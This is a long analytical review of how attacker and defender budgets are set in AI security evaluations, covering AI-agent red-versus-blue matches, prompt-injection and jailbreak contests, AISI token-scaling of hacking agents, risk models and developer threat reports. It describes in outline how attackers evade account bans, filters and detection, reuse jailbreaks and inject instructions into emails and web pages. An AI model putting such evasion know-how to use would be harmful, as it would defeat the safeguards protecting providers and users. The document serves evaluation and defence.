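Equal time is fair to two chess players because they have the same task. Attackers and defenders of a computer system have different tasks, since an attacker needs only one way in and the defender has to close all of them. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) came close to testing attack against defense with equal resources. In 23 matches, two teams of AI agents each defended a machine and attacked an identical one. Every agent used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, and every match lasted 15 minutes.

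The defenders fixed at least one weakness in 54.3% of cases, and the attackers broke in in 28.3%. But the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when their machine also had to remain fully available to users, and to 15.2% when they also had to keep every intruder out. Only the difference between 54.3% and 28.3% was statistically significant, but 23 matches are too few to rule out moderate differences in the other two comparisons. Still, the same contest with the same budgets can look like a win for either side, depending on what counts as a successful defence. The defenders also had more information, since they had the administrator password to their own machine and the attackers had only a network address.

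A supporter of parity can reply that this is a problem with scoring, and that the evaluator can require the defender to stop every attack. The attacker's advantage is also smaller in some settings. For example, a hosted chatbot's provider may close an attacker's account after blocking a few requests. The attacker then has to avoid detection every time, while the provider has to notice only a few attempts.

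The claim that any remaining difference reflects the defence is harder to justify. A provider doesn't know in advance which exchanges are attacks, so it has to run its filters on all of them. Suppose that filters add 0.8% to the computation for each answer, roughly the lowest figure among the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested, and that one exchange in 100,000 is an attack. For every attack, the provider then uses as much computation on filtering as it would on 800 ordinary answers, which may be far more than the attack took. An evaluator could therefore call the budgets equal or wildly unequal, depending on whether they counted the defender's computation per exchange or per attack.

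The premise can hold in a narrower form. Evaluators can compare two defences that add the same computation to ordinary traffic and refuse the same share of harmless requests, and give the attacker the same budget against each. Any difference in the attacker's success then reflects how effectively the defences use that computation and those refusals to stop attacks. However, this comparison does not establish how the attacker's budget should relate to the defender's.

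Security engineers would mostly reject the claim that real contests are nearly equal. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. His principle concerns only the attacker's knowledge, but later practice has extended the same caution to computing power, and designers usually assume a well-informed and well-funded attacker. Attackers set their budgets according to what they hope to gain. A teenager may spend an evening attacking a chatbot and an intelligence agency may spend a year, and neither has any reason to stop after matching the developer's budget. Nasr and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker with ample computation.

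A test that gives the attacker an unlimited budget cannot distinguish good defences from bad ones. With unlimited guesses, an attacker can break a password of 20 lower-case letters as surely as one of four. But a machine that can guess the four-letter password in under half a second would need more than 600 trillion years for the 20-letter one, which is why the longer password is better. Many defences for language models also work by making attacks take more effort, so a test that ignores effort would show no benefit from them.

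### Replacing the cap with a curve

Supporters of caps are right that a success rate means little without a budget, and that a defence can be worth having even if a persistent attacker eventually gets through. But the defender's spending is a poor guide to where to set the cap, as opponents argue. A low cap can make a weak defence look strong, and none of the four versions of parity prevents this.

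Evaluators can satisfy both by measuring how success changes with the attacker's budget. Feng and colleagues propose a metric called Budget@τ, the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate τ. Their law gives it from a test with n attempts:

Budget@τ ≈ n · [(1 − ASR@n) ÷ (1 − τ)]^(1/α)

Suppose two defended models have the growth rates compared earlier, α = 0.8 and α = 0.4, and attacks on both succeed on half of the goals within 100 attempts. The defences look identical under a cap of 100 attempts, and also against an unlimited attacker, who succeeds on nearly every goal under this law. Budget@95% distinguishes them, because reaching 95% success takes about 18 times as many attempts against the second model as against the first. The budget can also be measured in other units. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue for computation, because models that look robust under a query limit can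 fail badly when attackers choose methods that need little computation.

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) recommends a similar approach for prompt injection, after finding that existing white-box attacks broke several defences when given larger budgets. It proposes that attack success against a strong defence should rise only slightly even when the attacker's budget rises a lot. This is a good test of whether a defence merely delays attackers, but evaluators should report the success rates themselves as well as how much they rise. A defence that lets through 60% of attacks at 10 attempts and 62% at 1,000 hardly weakens as the budget grows, but it is weaker throughout that range than one that goes from 1% to 30%.

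## How security contests and red-versus-blue trials set budgets

Contest organisers have to announce their limits and scoring rules in advance, so they usually pick one budget cap rather than measure results across a range of budgets. They tend to give teams on the same side equal allowances, but few try to match the attackers' allowance to the defenders'. The cap usually applies to each team separately, so the total effort against a defence is uncapped and depends on how many teams take part.

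### Time and query limits for image classifiers

A 2017 contest at the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) came closest to giving attackers and defenders equal budgets. The rules in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) allowed every program, whether it attacked or defended, 500 seconds per batch of 100 images, or about five seconds per image. If a program ran over, the organisers cut it off and gave it the next batch. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), the limit included start-up time, and the programs ran on the same type of graphics card.

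However, the budgets were equal only per image. An attack altered each of the 5,000 test images once, while a defence had to classify the output of every attack. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which describes the winning defence, reports 91 attacks designed to cause any wrong label and 65 designed to cause a chosen one. A defence that used its full time allowance on all of them would have run for about 1,080 hours, while a single attack would have run for seven.

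The attackers could not query the defences, so they had to prepare images likely to fool classifiers they had never seen. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) won both attack tracks. In the track that accepted any wrong label, its attack took only ten steps against a group of eight known classifiers. The time limit probably favoured short attacks like this one, but it doesn't seem to have decided the defence track, where the winner was much faster than the other top entries.

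The NeurIPS 2018 contest let attackers query the classifiers, within limits that *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) gives as 1,000 queries per image and 900 seconds per ten images. The classifiers had to judge each image without remembering earlier ones. This rule kept the test simple, but it also prevented defenders from detecting a long series of nearly identical queries, as a real website could.

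According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which describes the winning defence, the organisers ran the five best attacks against each classifier and scored it by the size of the smallest image change that fooled it. The winner's average was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's. If an attack failed, the organisers substituted a plain grey image, so the failure counted as a very large change. Each attack could make 1,000 queries per image, the cap in the rules, so a classifier had to withstand up to 5,000 across the five attacks.

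A cap of 1,000 queries favours attacks that make progress early. In Chen, Jordan and Wainwright's tests on small photos, HopSkipJump's altered images were close to the originals after 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needed many more to get as close. *Guessing Smart* (2018) took second place in the track where attacks had to produce a chosen label, using a method that saves queries by biasing its random guesses towards promising changes. A contest with a cap of 20,000 might have ranked the attacks differently.

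### Scored chats in a capture-the-flag

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams try to obtain a hidden string called the flag. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues ran one at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, and describe it in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024). The flag was a six-character secret in a language model's instructions. Some teams built defences around GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B, and others tried to make the defended models reveal the secret.

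Every team received $20 in credits to query the models, whether it attacked, defended or did both. A defence could have three parts: extra instructions for the model, a Python program that filtered its answers, and a prompt for a second model that filtered them again. Each part could have at most 512 characters. The defended model also had to remain useful for ordinary questions. The organisers accepted 44 of the 72 submitted defences.

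Attackers could first practise on copies of each defence that held other secrets. The rules put no limit on practice apart from the server's rate limits, although it presumably used up some of a team's credit. In the scored stage, a team that extracted a secret earned:

score = [max(0, 1,050 − 50 · chats) + bonus] · 0.85^n

"Chats" is the number of scored conversations the team had opened with that defence, and n is the number of teams that had extracted the secret. The bonus went to the first few teams. Before the bonus and the scaling, a team earned 1,000 points if it needed one chat, 550 if it needed ten, and none if it needed 21 or more. Each team also had only ten guesses per secret.

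This penalized repeated attempts, but it left out much of the attackers' work. Practice chats carried no penalty, and neither did extra messages within a scored chat. In the published data, which include practice, about 3% of chats with a single attacker message succeeded, compared with 10% of those with four or more. The difference may only reflect attackers continuing conversations that looked promising, but a team could still save points by asking more in each chat. Some teams also worked out from a filter's reactions whether they had the right secret, without using a scored attempt.

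The scaling factor reduced the penalty further. After ten teams had extracted a secret, the factor was 0.85^10, or about 0.2, so an additional chat lowered a successful team's score by about 10 points instead of 50.

Attackers broke every defence at least once, but they held 137,063 chats in total, or about 3,100 per defence. If a defence leaked its secret in only one chat in 1,000, and chats were independent, 3,100 chats would have about a 96% chance of breaking it. The contest therefore could not show whether any defence would have held up against someone with a few dozen tries.

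The success rate also depends on whether one counts chats or pairings of an attacking team with a defence. Only 4% of chats succeeded, but 610 of the 1,186 pairings (51%) had at least one success. The contest ranked defences mainly by how many teams broke them, which makes sense because a team's repeated failures then don't make a defence look stronger.

### Free failures in LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) did not penalise failed attempts at all. Participants sent emails with hidden instructions to a simulated AI assistant, trying to make it send an unauthorised email. To succeed, a message had to reach the model, get past the defences and trigger the right action with the right content. The first phase had 40 combinations of task, model and defence, and ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

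The organisers gave each team a large query allowance and did not penalise failed submissions. Teams earned more points for solving a combination earlier and for solving one that few others had solved. A team that succeeded on its thousandth attempt could therefore outscore a team that started later and succeeded on its second.

The organisers instead limited the defenders by false-positive rate, tuning each detector to flag less than 5% of harmless emails. They did not require the detectors to use equal computation. This affects the comparison between detectors because the best single one, a language model that judged each email, used much more computation than a text classifier.

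The table shows results for the hardest task, in which the attacker also had to extract a figure from another email. The success rates are for GPT-4o-mini. The last column covers both models in the contest and includes only teams that eventually succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 55 |
| TaskTracker, which reads the model's internal signals | 44% | 165 |
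| Language-model judge | 32% | 535 |
| All defences together | 17% | not reported |

In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions achieved their full goal. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that this rate reflects both how hard a defence is to beat and how much effort teams put into attacking it, since a team might submit hundreds of versions against one defence and then reuse the best version elsewhere. They prefer the share of teams that succeeded. Without a tight cap on submissions, however, that share also rises when teams are more patient.

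A limit of 100 submissions per team would probably have widened the gap between the classifier and the judge, but the averages can't show by how much. The judge's average was 535 with a standard deviation of about 960, so a few very long searches may account for much of that average.

The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April 2025. Nobody broke GPT-4o-mini when all the defences worked together. This supports combining defences, but several budgets had also changed. Teams made about 3,800 submissions per combination, down from 9,300 in the first phase. A new blocklist also stopped them from reusing earlier successes or close paraphrases, so some of their previous work no longer helped them.

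The combined defence was also allowed more false alarms than a single detector. The organisers checked four detectors on 1,000 real business emails. Each flagged at most 5.7% of the emails, but together they flagged 10%. A fairer test would make each detector less sensitive until the combination raised no more false alarms than one detector alone, and then measure how many teams still got through.

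Time between rounds can help defenders more than attackers. In Amazon's Nova AI Challenge, attacking and defending teams met in three tournaments. *RedTWIZ* (2025), one attacking team's account, reports an attack success rate of 27.8% in the first tournament. The team then expanded from four attack strategies to seven and added a planner to choose between them, and its rate rose to 34.9% in the second. In the third, it refined its strategies and added another planner, but its rate fell to 12.3%. The team says attackers must keep innovating because defenders adapt to known attacks. The third result combined an automated score with human annotations, so a change in scoring may explain some of the drop.

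Success rates per submission are especially hard to compare between contests. The rate was 4% at SaTML, below 1% in LLMail-Inject, and about 3% in a Gray Swan contest in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Gray Swan contest, in which participants attacked agents based on 22 models. An automated judge assessed the attacks, and human experts handled appeals. Abdelnabi and colleagues report about 1.8 million attempts, of which some 60,000 succeeded. The three contests had different goals and different penalties for failing, so the rates don't show which systems were weakest.

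### No common rule for the two sides

The next table puts the limits side by side.

| Contest | Attackers' cap | Defenders' cap | Unit | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | 500 seconds per 100 images | The same | Machine time | Accuracy of each defence against every attack |
| NeurIPS 2018 | 1,000 queries per image | No memory of earlier images | Queries | Smallest change that fools the classifier |
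| SaTML 2024 | $20 per team, ten guesses per secret | $20 per team, 512 characters per part | Dollars, guesses, characters | Attackers lose 50 points per scored chat |
| LLMail-Inject | Large allowance of submissions | Under 5% false alarms per detector | Submissions, false alarms | Early and rare solutions earn more |

These contests share no convention for matching attacker budgets to defender budgets. Their organisers treated rival teams on the same side alike, as a fair ranking requires. They limited defenders mostly by restricting the form of the defence or its effect on ordinary users. Those limits are reasonable, since a defence that blocks everything would win any contest that ignored usefulness. However, they can't be converted into a number of attacker queries or seconds.

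Even among contestants on the same side, equality has become harder to enforce now that they can use AI agents. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) surveys how ordinary hacking contests have responded. Several national finals ban AI and have proctors walk the room. The 2026 qualifiers for DEF CON, a large hacking conference, allowed players to use AI, but not to solve a challenge outright, and let them declare how much they had used. Grey CTF openly encouraged AI. DiceCTF 2026 had no AI policy, and competing seriously there effectively required using AI.

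If a contest allows AI without capping its use, a team's spending on models becomes part of its attack budget. Two teams with the same number of players and the same 48 hours may then have very different resources.

### Equal allowances in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, paid for the computation in the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched open-source software for security flaws and repaired them. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for calls to commercial language models, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). The systems ran without human help for about 143 hours.

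The contest had no separate red and blue sides. Each system looked for flaws as an attacker would and then fixed them as a defender would, and its team decided how to divide the money between the two. The scoring favoured repair:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A working repair | 3 to 6 |
| A correct verdict on a flaw report | 0.5 to 1 |
| Findings linked to the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

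The rules rewarded speed and accuracy but gave no points for saving money. Most submissions earned fewer points the later they were made, down to half at the last minute. Inaccurate systems also lost part of their score, about 6% if half of their submissions on a challenge were correct and 13% if only 40% were. Theori, one of the finalists, lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions and finished third, 8.7 points behind the second-place team, so it would have finished second without the penalty.

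No team used up either allowance. The teams' ranking by spending on language models matched their final ranking, except that one pair was swapped. But Zhang and colleagues found that reliability explained most of the differences in score. Two leading systems largely stopped scoring partway through, and the system in last place crashed early when its main scheduler ran out of memory. A crashed system stops both scoring and spending, so spending may partly reflect how long each system kept working.

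The limits teams set for themselves sometimes mattered more than DARPA's. Team Atlanta, the winner, allowed its system 30 minutes to repair each flaw because it had to handle dozens at once. For one flaw in Wireshark, a very large program, building the software took most of that time, and the repair failed. One of the team's repair agents later fixed the same flaw in a laboratory test. Another finalist, Shellphish, reported that it had misconfigured its language-model budget.

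Zhang and colleagues also tested how cheaply the flaws could be repaired. They gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, an input that triggered each of the 63 planted flaws and let it try each repair three times. It repaired 33 flaws correctly, and the model calls cost $119.53 in total. That total excludes the work of finding the flaws and the week experts spent checking the repairs. Still, it suggests that about half the repairs could be made for a tiny fraction of the $50,000. They estimate that a system that reliably applied such standard techniques could have placed in the top three.

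Equal allowances during the final didn't make the teams' total investment equal. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its system, teams could train their own language models beforehand and run them on the contest's cloud allowance. Five teams also brought collections of test inputs gathered before the contest. The allowance didn't cover this preparation, a gap that also arises when a team prepares an attack on an image classifier offline.

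### Timed matches and dollar values

Matches between AI agents set a red side against a blue side more directly, usually with a time limit. In Balassone and colleagues' 15-minute matches, the defenders' lead depended on whether they also had to keep the machine available and keep every intruder out. Both sides had the same amount of time, but their instructions put them in different positions. Balassone and colleagues told the attackers that they had 15 minutes and should use the quickest methods, while the defenders' published instructions did not mention the limit. An agent that expects more time may start with a careful survey and run out of time before making the repair, so part of the defenders' performance could reflect poor pacing.

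The rules also barred attackers from overloading the machine, destroying system files, or guessing passwords and directory names by brute force. The ban on brute force removes an attack that benefits directly from a larger budget. The results therefore apply to attackers who have to find a weakness quickly, and are weak evidence about attackers who can keep guessing for days.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) sets a 20-minute limit for similar matches. A match ends early if one team captures all the other side's most protected flags. Stopping early saves computation once the result is clear, but both sides may use much less than their allowance, and a quick win gives no information about later attacks.

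A contest with a time limit treats a minor break-in and a disastrous one alike unless its scoring separates them. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead compares attacking and defending agents by their dollar impact on real-world systems. This puts both sides' results on one scale, but it doesn't by itself equalise their budgets. An agent that prevents $1,000 of damage for $10 has the same impact as one that does so for $900, so an evaluator would still have to report what each side spent.

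### What a lower token cap would have concluded

Contests seldom publish results at several budgets, but the UK's AISI has done so for AI agents on hacking tasks. The agents attack fixed systems without a live defender, so these tests isolate the effect of the attacker's budget. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger budgets than usual, with limits of 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's.

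The total of 50 million tokens covers everything the model reads and writes, including text it rereads at later steps. An agent can't hold that much in context at once, so when its record of the task grows too long, the test software replaces the older parts with a summary and the agent continues from there.

AISI found that each doubling of the number of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If the pattern continued, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt.

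AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much a cap can change the conclusion. It measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. These are the results an evaluator would have reported at different caps:

| Cap per attempt | What the evaluator would have concluded |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | The leading agents have a time horizon of about 2 hours |
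| 10 million tokens | About 8% of the tasks are unsolved that agents did solve with up to 50 million |
| Under 30 million tokens | No tested model can complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours |
| 50 million tokens | The leading agents have a time horizon of about 14 hours |

The token cap also changes how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the lower cap gave a doubling time of eight months, the higher one would give five. Newer models make better use of long attempts, so a low cap underestimates their abilities more than those of older models.

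The exact horizons are less certain than the direction of the change. In an earlier analysis, AISI said its longest narrow hacking task would take a person 12 hours. Unless it has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour figure comes from extending a fitted curve. The same analysis found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at that cap. The two-hour figure may describe a trend across several models rather than the best model's performance.

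A shortage of tokens is probably not the only reason agents fail at longer tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens needed for a task grew roughly as the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If tokens were the only obstacle, 20 times as many would have extended the time horizon at least 20-fold, but it grew about sevenfold.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) gives the curves behind some of these results. Ten models attempted 71 hacking tasks five times each, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. By the researchers' definition, all ten were still improving at the cap, but that definition requires a rate of only one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling. With 355 attempts per model, two successes in the second half of the token budget would be enough to meet it.

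The results for The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, show why a flat curve can be ambiguous. Five models attempted it with up to 100 million tokens, and two levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off after completing most of the steps. An evaluator who reported only that more tokens no longer helped would have described both models the same way.

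McFadyen and colleagues calculated success at lower token caps from the same long attempts, by checking whether each had succeeded within that many tokens. Kassianik and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because the model, the task and the attempt all stay the same. However, an agent that has 50 million tokens may explore widely at first, while one told it has only 2.5 million could take a more direct route, so the calculated results for low caps may be somewhat too low. Croce and Hein found the same weakness in attacks on image classifiers.

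In Kassianik and colleagues' defensive task, agents answered questions about past intrusions, and extra money barely helped. Agents often spent it on more log searches after they had already missed the important field. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score while using less money and fewer tokens than some weaker entries.

A single attempt is affordable even with a large token cap. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost about $10 and none cost more than $60. At that rate, running 71 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $3,550 per model. The latest models have reached still higher success rates with budgets above 100 million tokens, so measuring the full relationship between budget and success rate is likely to become more expensive.

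Irregular suggests choosing a cap by looking at the cost per success. This is very high at low caps, where few attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again at high caps, where the extra money mostly extends attempts that have already made a fatal mistake. AISI recommends finding the lowest point. That works well for estimating what an economical attacker would pay, but it can set the cap too low for measuring danger. Suppose 100 attempts cost $200 and produce 20 successes at a low cap, but cost $1,000 and produce 30 at a high cap. The low cap is cheaper, at $10 per success instead of about $33, but it misses a third of the successes. An attacker who expects to gain $10,000 from a break-in would pay for the longer attempts.

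## Whether results at a fixed budget predict risk in deployment

In deployment, nobody caps the attacker's budget. To forecast harm from an attack success rate, an evaluator would also have to know how many people will attack the system, how skilled and patient they are, how much they value a success, and what the defender will do in the meantime.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how these quantities could fit together for one kind of misuse. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks on a project that could cause large-scale harm, with help from an AI assistant. The expected harm per year is:

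a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

Here a is the number of such projects per year, D is the average damage when one succeeds, f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests time t. The assistant's contribution is the result minus the harm expected without the assistant.

Red-teaming results enter the risk model only through p(t). Testers record how long they take to get a set of harmful requests answered despite the safeguards, and the risk model adds that time to the project's length. Suppose 50 people start such a project each year, it takes 20 days with an assistant without safeguards, and 5% of those who finish succeed. If 40% of the 50 are willing to work for 20 days, there will be one success per year on average.

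Suppose the safeguards add 30 days. The average falls to 0.25 successes per year if only 10% of the 50 would invest 50 days, but only to 0.875 if 35% would. The safeguards remove 75% of the risk in the first case and 12.5% in the second, although the red-team result is the same in both. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement to estimate how patient attackers are, and they describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

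### Rare successes and many exposures

For prompt injection, risk in deployment can depend more on the number of exposures than on anything the test measures. Suppose a malicious email has a 0.1% chance of hijacking an assistant that reads it. A test with 15 attempts would show no successes 98.5% of the time (0.999^15). But if a million assistants each read one such email, about 1,000 of them would be hijacked.

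A tester would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 0.1%. The tester would need about three million to be equally confident that a million exposures would produce less than one success on average.

Risk in deployment also depends on how often assistants encounter attacks. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from a public archive for known injection phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. They also had 13 models summarise pages with injected instructions. The models followed those instructions in at most 8% of trials when they received a page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the input preserved the page's structure.

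An agent that read a million of these pages at random would therefore encounter about eight injections and, even at 8%, obey fewer than one on average. It would have to read about 125 billion pages to encounter a million injections. Many of the injections were also harmless, and the most common template was just a request for random numbers.

This is probably too reassuring, because a search for known phrases misses new ones, agents don't choose pages at random, and an attacker can email a particular company's assistant directly. Still, an evaluator who multiplies a success rate by the number of pages read, rather than the number of attacks encountered, could overestimate the harm by a factor of 100,000.

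### When an attacker gives up

An attacker who weighs costs against gains will make another attempt only while

p · V > c

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the value of success and c is the cost of the attempt. If p stayed at 0.1%, a success were worth $100 and an attempt cost one cent, each attempt would bring in ten cents on average, and the attacker would have no reason to stop before succeeding.

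But when goals differ in difficulty, p falls with every failure. In the earlier invented example with α = 0.6 and β = 5.4, the attempt after j failures succeeds with probability 0.6/(6 + j), so the attacker gives up after about 0.6 · V/c − 6 failures.

Account bans raise c, the cost per attempt. If each attempt carries a 10% risk of losing an account that costs $5 to replace, c rises from one cent to 51 cents. The table shows when attackers give up and the share of goals they would have achieved by then.

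| Value of a success | Attempts without bans | Goals broken | Attempts with bans | Goals broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 594 | 94% | 6 | 37% |
| $100 | 5,994 | 99% | 112 | 85% |
| $10,000 | about 600,000 | 99.9% | about 11,800 | 99% |

Bans do a lot to stop people with little to gain but have almost no effect on those with a lot to gain. By the same arithmetic, a test cap of 100 attempts in this example represents an attacker who values a success at about 175 times the cost of an attempt.

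Real attackers may continue longer than the rule implies. An attacker who learns from refusals may accept a loss on early attempts because they improve later ones. And if a successful attack works many times, V is the total value of all those uses.

### What real attackers spend

Threat reports from AI developers give some idea of real budgets. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The largest were distillation campaigns, in which companies broke Anthropic's rules by collecting Claude's answers and reasoning to train their own models. The last column of the table below divides traffic by the number of accounts.

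| Company, according to Anthropic | Fraudulent accounts | Traffic | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million exchanges in a day | about 850 |
| Zhipu, reasoning extraction | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in ten days | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 1,500 | over 400,000 requests in 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | almost 300,000 requests in ten days | about 6 |

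Most of these exchanges were ordinary tasks whose answers served as training data, not jailbreak attempts, but they show how many queries a well-funded group can make. A limit of 100 requests per account per day would still have allowed Alibaba 350,000 requests a day, and Moonshot's average account was about as busy as an ordinary user's.

Smaller operators use the same methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links several banned accounts to one Russian-speaking malware developer who worked through proxies. In 2026, Google described software that registers premium accounts automatically, gets past CAPTCHA and text-message checks, and cancels the subscriptions immediately. Other tools pool many accounts behind one address.

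Some attackers pay nothing for their queries. Anthropic describes a hacktivist whose campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys. Someone else pays the token price that an evaluator includes in c for such an attacker. The risk of losing a key still counts, but only for the effort needed to steal another.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. They scored each account's risk from its apparent intentions, the help the model could give, and the actual or potential consequences. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. An evaluator who assumes that real attackers are unskilled, and therefore low-risk, would misjudge many of them. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in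 detail, and Claude graded the skill.

### Attacks found once and used many times

A test with a capped budget usually starts over for each goal, while a real attacker can search once and then reuse what works. In one distillation campaign, an unnamed company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different technique for extracting its reasoning. The great majority failed, but the company then used the successful techniques in a larger attack.

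Someone who saw only the first 12,000 requests would have measured a low success rate per attempt. If the company then used its best technique a million times (an invented figure), those 12,000 search requests would add only about 0.012 requests per use. By then, the best technique's success rate would matter far more than the average across all techniques.

Reuse is common among less ambitious attackers too. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the roughly 15,400 injections in their full collection, which also drew on two search engines for internet-connected servers. In another of Anthropic's cases, a criminal found one way into an AI company's systems and tried it, with small changes, on about thirty such companies in four days.

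Attackers can also search for working attacks where the defender can't see them, so the target's logs don't record the effort. The GCG experiment described earlier shows this is possible for jailbreaks. Hackers already work this way against ordinary software. One group in Anthropic's report tested its exploits on laboratory copies of security products, and another had AI agents rebuild its malware until the security products no longer detected it.

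Falling prices add to these effects. In the break-even example, halving c roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker will make. AISI notes that the cost of developing a system with a given capability has historically fallen quickly. That cost is different from the price per answer, but its fall suggests that attacker models of a given skill will also become easier to get.

### Bans, patches and single chances

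Defenders also respond during deployment, but most tests leave this out. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring bans separately. In their main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second team finds out how much time to add by trying to open new accounts under the provider's identity checks.

In the recorded cases, bans have delayed users only briefly. In May 2026, Anthropic banned a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, but the operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them at once, and it can demand proof of identity.

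Safeguards sometimes make an attacker give up on a model. Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities but abandoned the attempt after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the results. Its employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. The virology platform similarly used more permissive models for prompts that Claude would refuse.

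Better safeguards on one model may shift some misuse to other models without preventing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Shifting misuse to another model still helps if that model is less capable. In one case Anthropic reported, classifiers confined a researcher working on bird flu to the company's weakest models, which Anthropic estimated gave mostly clerical help.

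Patches limit how long an attack stays useful. If people use a jailbreak 1,000 times a day, a patch after one day allows 1,000 uses and a patch after 30 days allows 30,000. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing suddenly and found that, with their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the danger threshold, so a developer who responded within a month would be in time. They assumed that news of the jailbreak would not lead more people to start dangerous projects, which seems optimistic. They also concede that the developer would probably be too slow to prevent harms that need only a few requests. Patching doesn't protect open-weight models, because a developer cannot patch copies that others have downloaded.

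An agent that opens a web page often reads an injected instruction there only once, and the attacker may never learn the result. For an attacker with one target, the success rate at one attempt is therefore more realistic than the rate at 100. For Opus 4.5, these rates were 4.7% and 63%. But an attacker with a private copy of the same agent can make 99 attempts on the copy first, then use the best one on the target.

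Few prompt injections on the open web seem to involve much preparation. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google's scan mostly found pranks and experiments by individual site owners, who did not use the advanced methods from recent research. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Attackers may also target the software around a model rather than the model itself, and the model's attack success rate does not measure that risk. Google reported in 2026 that it had not seen threat actors achieve a breakthrough against the core security of leading models. They were attacking the surrounding software instead, and in March criminals compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects applications to AI providers.

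### Expert hours and bounties

AISI's records of expert time come closest to measuring the effort needed to break a hosted model's safeguards. The rise from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models was for biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that breaking one model's biological safeguards took about five hours, while getting it to answer other harmful requests took about ten minutes. He also said that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

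The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 the team got past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The similarity to the earlier seven-hour result doesn't show that progress has stopped, because the two results cover different subjects and the models may come from different companies.

Suppose an expert's time is worth $200 an hour. A seven-hour jailbreak then costs $1,400, which would put off many casual users. If the expert shares it with 1,000 people, the cost falls to $1.40 per person. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but a novice who can find a working one online doesn't need to develop it. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teamers to search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would.

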